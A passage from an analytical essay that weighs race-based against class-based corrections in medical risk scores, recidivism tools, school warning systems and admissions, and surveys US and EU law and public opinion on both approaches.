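| Black | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| White | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Black and white patients have the same underlying risk, but a blank history on the form means something different for each group. A model that includes race can account for this, so it raises the scores of Black patients with no recorded history and lowers those of white patients with none.

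Zink and colleagues compared colorectal cancer prediction models with and without race, using records on 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study who had never had the disease. Family history predicted the disease better for white participants than for Black participants, and the model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black people in the highest-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening.

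This explanation does not depend on any biological difference between races, and it could hold even if race only stands in for social conditions. A class measure could replace race here only if it also showed whose records were incomplete. Income might partly show this if families lacked diagnoses because they could not afford doctors. Zink and colleagues compared models with and without race, so their results do not show whether a class measure would work. Better records would also solve the problem, much as a better prediction target did in the health-cost algorithm.

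The best result for class measures comes from a study of heart failure. Segar and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in hospital, using data from about 124,000 patients (*Machine Learning–Based Models Incorporating Social Determinants of Health vs Traditional Models for Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Patients With Heart Failure*, 2022). Separate models for Black patients and for everyone else performed no better than one model for all. When the researchers added postcode-level social measures to the medical ones, predictions improved for Black patients but not for others. Were and colleagues describe the added measures as covering location, income, wealth, language and education.

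The results from Segar and colleagues and from PREVENT can both be true because the models predict different things. Segar and colleagues predicted hospital deaths among heart-failure patients, for which a few days of laboratory results and vital signs matter most, and a patient's neighbourhood may indicate how late they sought care. PREVENT estimates risk over ten years in people who mostly feel well. But Segar and colleagues compared medical predictors with and without social ones, so the improvement for Black patients does not prove that social measures can replace race wherever race is informative.

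### When a high score brings supervision or a label

The medical models that include class or race use it as a predictor, and a higher score generally brings more care. In criminal justice, using class this way works against poor people. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, studied 34,794 people under federal supervision after a conviction. Probation officers scored them with a tool that covers criminal history, education and employment, drug use, social ties and attitudes, but not race. A higher score can mean closer supervision.

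A given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white people, so the tool was fairly well calibrated. Black people's scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on average, and criminal history accounted for 66 percent of this difference. Education and employment accounted for only part of the remaining third, so removing them would probably leave most of the racial gap in place.

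Keeping those items does not correct for class either. Someone who left school early and has no job scores higher than an otherwise identical person with a degree and a salary. Starr and Holder objected to this, and Kahlenberg wants a class measure to do the opposite. The study's outcome was arrest, so the calibration result cannot show whether police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. The study did not test a lower score or a higher cut-off for poor people.

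Wisconsin's schools are an intermediate case. The state's Dropout Early Warning System predicts, years in advance, whether each student will finish high school on time, so that schools can help those at risk. Its predictors have included test scores, attendance, discipline records, race and eligibility for subsidised lunches. A warning can also lower teachers' expectations of a student. *False Alarm* (The Markup, 2023) reported on an internal state analysis of students who received a warning. The share who graduated on time was 42 percentage points higher among Black students than among white students.

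*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of these predictions. The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. Labelling students as high-risk may have raised their graduation rates by a few percentage points, or had no effect. Accurate scores were evidently not enough to help students, perhaps because schools lacked the money or staff to act on them.

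The researchers then proposed that the state choose whom to help using only the features of schools and districts. They argued that this would direct help as efficiently as individual scores did. Dropping out depends heavily on where a student goes to school, so the school's circumstances already provide much of the information in the individual predictors.

The Wisconsin finding seems to conflict with the evidence from Chicago, where neighbourhood tiers missed many poor students, but the two systems had different purposes. Chicago selected the highest scorers in each tier, who are unusual in deprived areas. Wisconsin tried to identify students at risk of dropping out, who are much more typical of struggling schools. A measure of place can therefore work well for identifying students at risk but badly for selecting high scorers.

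Of these proposals, Wisconsin's school-based rule is the closest to class-based correction, because it would use students' surroundings to decide who gets help, rather than as one input to a risk score. It would also allow tutors to be sent to a struggling school without labelling any individual child. But Perdomo and colleagues compared the rule with individual scores that already included race, so their results do not show how it compares with a rule based on race. The rule would also miss at-risk students in successful schools.

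### The missing comparison

No published study appears to use a model that predicts a real outcome to compare race-based and class-based corrections on the same people. The medical studies change a score's inputs, and those that lower the cut-off lower it for everyone. Ellison and Pathak compared racial and low-income bonuses on the same Chicago applicants, but their simulation selected students by exam scores and grades, and no one could observe how the students it selected would have performed.

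Health records like Kaiser's already contain most of what such a test needs, including race, neighbourhood deprivation, predicted risk and later heart attacks, but researchers would have to collect household incomes. They could start with PREVENT's single 5 percent cut-off and allow, say, 1,000 extra statin prescriptions under each of three rules. The first rule would lower the cut-off for Black patients until all 1,000 were allocated, the second would do the same for patients from the most deprived areas, and the third for patients with low household incomes. Researchers could then count how many of the people added under each rule went on to have heart attacks, and how many were Black or poor. They would need to adjust the heart attack count for patients who were already taking statins, because statins prevent some heart attacks.

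## Are class-based corrections safer in law and politics?

An American institution that wants to narrow a racial gap has a legal reason to base corrections on class rather than race, whatever the evidence on accuracy. Courts treat almost any official decision based on race as suspect, but they let governments distinguish between rich and poor for any sensible purpose. However, federal officials now regard it as racial discrimination when an institution lowers its cut-off for poor applicants because it expects many of them to be Black, and the courts have not fully settled whether it is.

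### Strict scrutiny and the Harvard ruling

American courts apply *strict scrutiny* when a government classifies people by race. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. A law that distinguishes by income needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, which is easy to show. In San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez (1973), a case about unequal school funding, the Supreme Court declined to give poverty the same protection as race.

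The Constitution binds only public bodies, but Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by anyone who takes federal money, including private universities. A bank must obey credit law and an 1866 statute that gives everyone the same right to make contracts. The IRS's *Racial Nondiscrimination in Private Schools* (2026), a proposed tax rule, notes that the Supreme Court has applied that statute equally to people of every race since 1976. C, the white applicant who lost his loan because of a racial cut-off in the example of eight, might therefore have a claim.

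Racial cut-offs were legally vulnerable long before 2023. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's practice of giving undergraduate applicants automatic points for race, because it was mechanical and often decisive. On the same day it upheld the law school programme that Wilson admired, whose staff considered race while reading each applicant's file. A model that adds a fixed racial bonus is as mechanical as Michigan's points, so a public university could hardly have defended one even in 2003.

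In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that the programmes had goals too vague for judges to measure, used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end date. It also repeated that making up for discrimination by society at large is not a compelling interest. A developer could avoid vagueness by setting an exact target for racial parity, but the Court has long treated racial balancing for its own sake as unconstitutional, so an exact target would probably make the correction harder to defend.

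The ruling concerned decisions about individual applicants, so it has little bearing on audits, which change nobody's result. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if it relates to their character or abilities. But the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and opponents of race-neutral diversity plans have relied on that sentence since.

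### The plan at Thomas Jefferson High School

Thomas Jefferson is a highly selective public school in Fairfax County, Virginia. In 2020 its school board dropped the entrance exam and guaranteed places to the top 1.5 percent of students at each local middle school. The school judged applicants on grades and essays, and gave extra credit for factors such as low family income or attending a middle school that had sent few students before. The people choosing students did not know any applicant's name, race or sex.

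Asian American applicants received between 65 and 75 percent of offers under the old system, according to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*. Under the new one they received 54.36 percent, although they made up slightly less than half of the applicants. The Coalition for TJ sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour in 2022. The Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a month before the Harvard ruling.

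The two sides used different baselines. Asian Americans' share of offers had fallen by at least ten percentage points from the old system, but they were still more successful than any other group of applicants. White students, for example, made up 23.86 percent of applicants and received 22.36 percent of offers, according to a summary by the law firm LCW. The appeals court preferred the comparison with other applicants and also found no intent to harm Asian Americans. Judge Toby Heytens, who was in the majority, also wrote a separate opinion. He thought the coalition's argument would make a neutral policy unconstitutional merely because the board hoped to admit more Black and Hispanic students, or because one group did slightly worse than before, according to Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ*.

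Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) urged the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the board had sought racial balance by indirect means. The Court refused in February 2024. Alito (2024), in a dissent from that refusal in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* that Clarence Thomas joined, called the appeals court's understanding of intentional discrimination "patently incorrect and dangerous". By refusing to hear the case, the Court did not endorse the appeals court's decision, which binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

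Courts elsewhere have reached different results. In Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee (2023), the First Circuit upheld a temporary plan that allocated most places at Boston's exam schools by postcode, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too. In Chinese American Citizens Alliance of Greater New York v. Adams (2024), the Second Circuit revived a challenge to a New York City programme that reserves places at elite high schools for disadvantaged students from high-poverty schools. It held that if the city had meant to disadvantage Asian Americans, the plaintiffs could win by showing harm to some Asian American applicants, even if the group as a whole did well. That makes a class-based rule with a racial motive easier to challenge in New York than in Virginia.

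A model that uses race only in training partly resembles the Thomas Jefferson plan. In both, the designers consider race, but the person or model making the decision does not know the applicant's race. However, a school board can defend using grades and family hardship on educational grounds, while a debiasing method may adopt whatever weights narrow the gap, as the simulated employer's model did when it rewarded long hair. A judge could reasonably see such weights as a disguised racial preference.

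### The memorandum of July 2025

On 29 July 2025 Pamela Bondi, then Attorney General, sent federal agencies the Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). In it she defined an unlawful proxy as a neutral criterion that an organisation deliberately substitutes for a protected characteristic such as race. A criterion is suspect if the organisation chose it because it correlates with race, or applied it to help or harm people of a particular race. Bondi wrote that socioeconomic status, first-generation status and geographic diversity "must not be used if selected to prioritize individuals" by race.

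She did not object to helping poor people as such. The memorandum recommends criteria such as academic merit or financial hardship, if the organisation ignores demographic goals. It also accepts programmes for low-income students if the organisation applies them uniformly. *DOJ provides guidance on DEI and unlawful discrimination*, a commentary by the law firm Constangy, likewise concludes that an employer can presumably use class criteria to help disadvantaged people regardless of race.

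Suppose two universities give the same bonus to applicants with family incomes below $40,000. The first does so because it thinks, as Kahlenberg argues, that hardship lowers test scores. The second tried a dozen bonuses and kept the one that admitted the most Black students. Given the same applicants, both would admit the same people, but on Bondi's account only the second discriminates. On that account, the bank that raised its area bonus to reach a racial total would also be discriminating. Developers tend to keep every version of a model and its test results, so their motives may be unusually easy to prove.

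Bondi advised organisations to check whether a neutral criterion is a proxy for race before adopting it, and to document the answer. Such an audit is hard to do without racial data. But if an institution finds a racial gap and then changes its class measure to narrow that gap, it has produced evidence of a racial purpose.

| Practice | Position in the courts | Bondi's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off for one race | Unlawful in admissions; very hard to defend elsewhere | Unlawful, with rare exceptions |
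| Race used only in training | Unsettled | Suspect if meant to change racial results |
| Race used only in audits | Neither the Harvard nor the Thomas Jefferson ruling forbids it | Useful for checking proxies |
| Class rule adopted to help the poor | Lawful | Lawful |
| Class rule adopted for its racial effect | Upheld in Virginia; open to challenge elsewhere | Unlawful |

The memorandum is not law. Its sentence about socioeconomic status is one of the best practices that the Justice Department (2025) described as non-binding. Its definition of proxies appears in a separate list of practices that Bondi called unlawful, but judges can reject the department's interpretation. The Education Department had already tried to restrict diversity programmes through guidance in February 2025. A federal judge in Maryland, Stephanie Gallagher, struck that guidance down, partly because it stifled teachers'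 speech, and the government abandoned its appeal in January 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration drops legal appeal over anti-DEI funding threat* (2026).

Guidance can still change behaviour. A university that depends on federal research grants may drop a lawful programme rather than spend years defending it.

### Findings against universities

The Justice Department spent much of 2026 accusing universities of using race covertly. Black Enterprise's *Justice Department Finds UC Davis Medical School Discriminated In Admissions* (2026) reported one such finding in June, and the department made another against Duke's law school in August. By late September, Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026) also listed George Washington University and the University of California, San Francisco.

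On 1 October the Justice Department (2026) announced that UCLA's law school had discriminated against white and Asian applicants in three successive classes. It alleged that the school designed its essay questions to draw out applicants' race, and that staff had told prospective students how to reveal it. The school had also rejected white and Asian applicants whose scores on the law school entrance test were the same as those of Black and Hispanic applicants it admitted. In 2024 and 2025 combined, half of the Black students admitted had scores no higher than those of 90 percent of the white students admitted. The school replied that it considers each applicant's achievements and experiences and is confident in its process (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions*).

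These are the department's conclusions, not a court's, and if the law school does not settle, the department will have to sue and prove them. Unequal outcomes for people with equal test scores are weak evidence, since law schools also consider grades, work and essays. The test-score gap between the admitted groups is more striking, but a class preference can produce such a gap too. At Payton in Chicago, the neighbourhood tiers produced a wider gap than bonus points for race and low income would have. A university that used only class could therefore appear from its test scores to have used race, and have to explain how it chose its criteria.

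Federal agencies have also been changing the rules. In September the Treasury and the IRS, the federal tax agency, proposed to end the tax exemption of any private school or university that discriminates by race for any purpose, including to remedy past discrimination. The rule would apply to tax years beginning after 31 May 2027. Gibson Dunn's *Treasury and IRS Propose Regulations Denying Tax-Exempt Status to Private Schools* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define discrimination or say whether the government must prove intent. On 2 November The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that the Justice and Education departments had withdrawn older guidance, some of it for colleges on race-conscious admissions.

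The tax proposal may conflict with Bondi's memorandum. In its economic analysis, the IRS suggests that schools could award scholarships by income or geography "in lieu of a racial or ethnic criterion", and adds that this may be the preferred way to comply while still directing money to certain students. It expects the new criteria to be less closely related to race and more closely related to disadvantage. A school that replaced a scholarship for Black students with one for students from poor districts, hoping to reach many of the same people, would be following the IRS's suggestion but might be doing what Bondi called unlawful.

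### The retreat from disparate impact

Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it has an unequal and unjustified effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. The doctrine gave companies a reason to look for racial gaps and for less discriminatory models, as Relman Colfax did at Upstart. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on the doctrine wherever possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. The Education Department announced the same change for schools and universities in July 2026 (*U.S. Department of Education Removes Disparate-Impact from Title VI Regulations*).

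Agencies cannot remove the disparate-impact doctrine from statutes. Congress wrote it into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which Kahlenberg defended, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest.

The Justice Department's retreat from disparate impact liability may make class-based rules easier to defend. Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI* suggests that a university could cite the new regulations if someone challenged its scholarships for first-generation students merely because minority students benefit more. The firm still expects the department to object if it finds evidence that the university chose the criterion because minority students benefit more from it. The firm also thinks federal action based on admissions statistics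 alone would contradict the government's own position.

### Loans for disadvantaged borrowers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, but allows them to set up *special purpose credit programmes* for economically disadvantaged people or to meet special social needs. Through these programmes, lenders could openly use race in borrowers' favour. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued a rule that took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer define such programmes by certain protected characteristics, including race. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* goes further, concluding that the rule practically ends for-profit lenders' ability to offer the programmes at all.

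A bank that gives poorer applicants a lower cut-off should not normally need such a programme, because low income is not a protected characteristic in credit law. But the Act does protect people who receive public assistance, so a bank that sorted applicants by welfare payments would be using a protected characteristic. Upstart's proposal to cut interest rates in disadvantaged census tracts would raise the question of why the company had picked those tracts.

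The same rule removes disparate impact from the regulation. A lender whose class-based correction leaves a large racial gap therefore faces less risk from the federal regulator than it did in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the Act, so a lender that stopped auditing by race would be taking a risk.

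### Europe

The European Union's equality directives cover sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not socioeconomic status. EU law therefore generally lets a bank treat poor applicants better or worse than rich ones. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions social origin and property, but it mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law. Some member states go further. France has banned discrimination by place of residence since 2014 and discrimination against people made vulnerable by their economic situation since 2016. A French lender that penalised applicants from deprived districts could break the residence rule without considering anyone's ethnicity.

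European law also has a version of disparate impact, called *indirect discrimination*. A neutral practice that particularly disadvantages an ethnic group is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015), the Court of Justice applied the race directive to an electricity company that had mounted its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and much lower elsewhere. The court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain of it. A model that treats a whole district as risky would raise similar questions.

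Racial preferences are not automatically safe in Europe either. The race directive lets governments compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. But in Abrahamsson (2000), a case about academic jobs, the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that favoured women over better-qualified men. A lower cut-off for an ethnic minority works much like that rule.

EU privacy law makes data on race harder to use than data on income. Racial or ethnic origin belongs to a special category of data that organisations may process only on limited grounds, while income and postcode are ordinary personal data. Article 10 of the AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and university admissions. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, if synthetic or anonymous data would not work, and if they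 delete the data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The exception lets a developer check whether a class-based rule has failed an ethnic group, but it does not authorise separate ethnic cut-offs.

### Polls and ballots

Wilson once hoped that race-neutral programmes would hold together a coalition that race-based ones divided. Polls on university admissions provide clearer evidence that race-based programmes divide people than that race-neutral ones unite them. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Americans disapproved of selective colleges considering race and 33 percent approved. Black respondents were more likely to approve than disapprove. Even in California, where Democrats dominate, voters chose by 57 to 43 percent in 2020 to keep the state's ban on racial preferences.

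Considering class is more popular than considering race, but not overwhelmingly so. In a 2022 Pew survey, 26 percent of people thought race should be at least a minor factor in college admissions, while nearly half said so about being the first in the family to attend college. A small majority therefore opposed giving any weight to even this common sign of disadvantage. Support might be higher for considering low income, since parents' education is only one part of class. These answers don't show how people would feel about a bank lending to poor applicants whom it considers riskier.

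The wording matters because many people want more racial diversity on campus but oppose considering race in admissions to achieve it. In a Washington Post and Schar School poll from October 2022, about 63 percent supported a ban on considering race in admissions, and about 64 percent thought programmes to increase racial diversity on campus were a good thing. A class preference that also increases diversity could appeal to people who gave both answers.

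Organised opponents are harder to satisfy than the public. The plans in Fairfax County, Boston and New York gave no one points for race, but all three ended up in court because parents believed that officials had chosen the criteria to reduce the number of Asian American students or, in Boston, white and Asian American students. Chicago's formula and the Texas plan for top students have lasted much longer. Texas kept its plan for decades with support from rural legislators, whose mostly white districts also gained places at the state's best universities.
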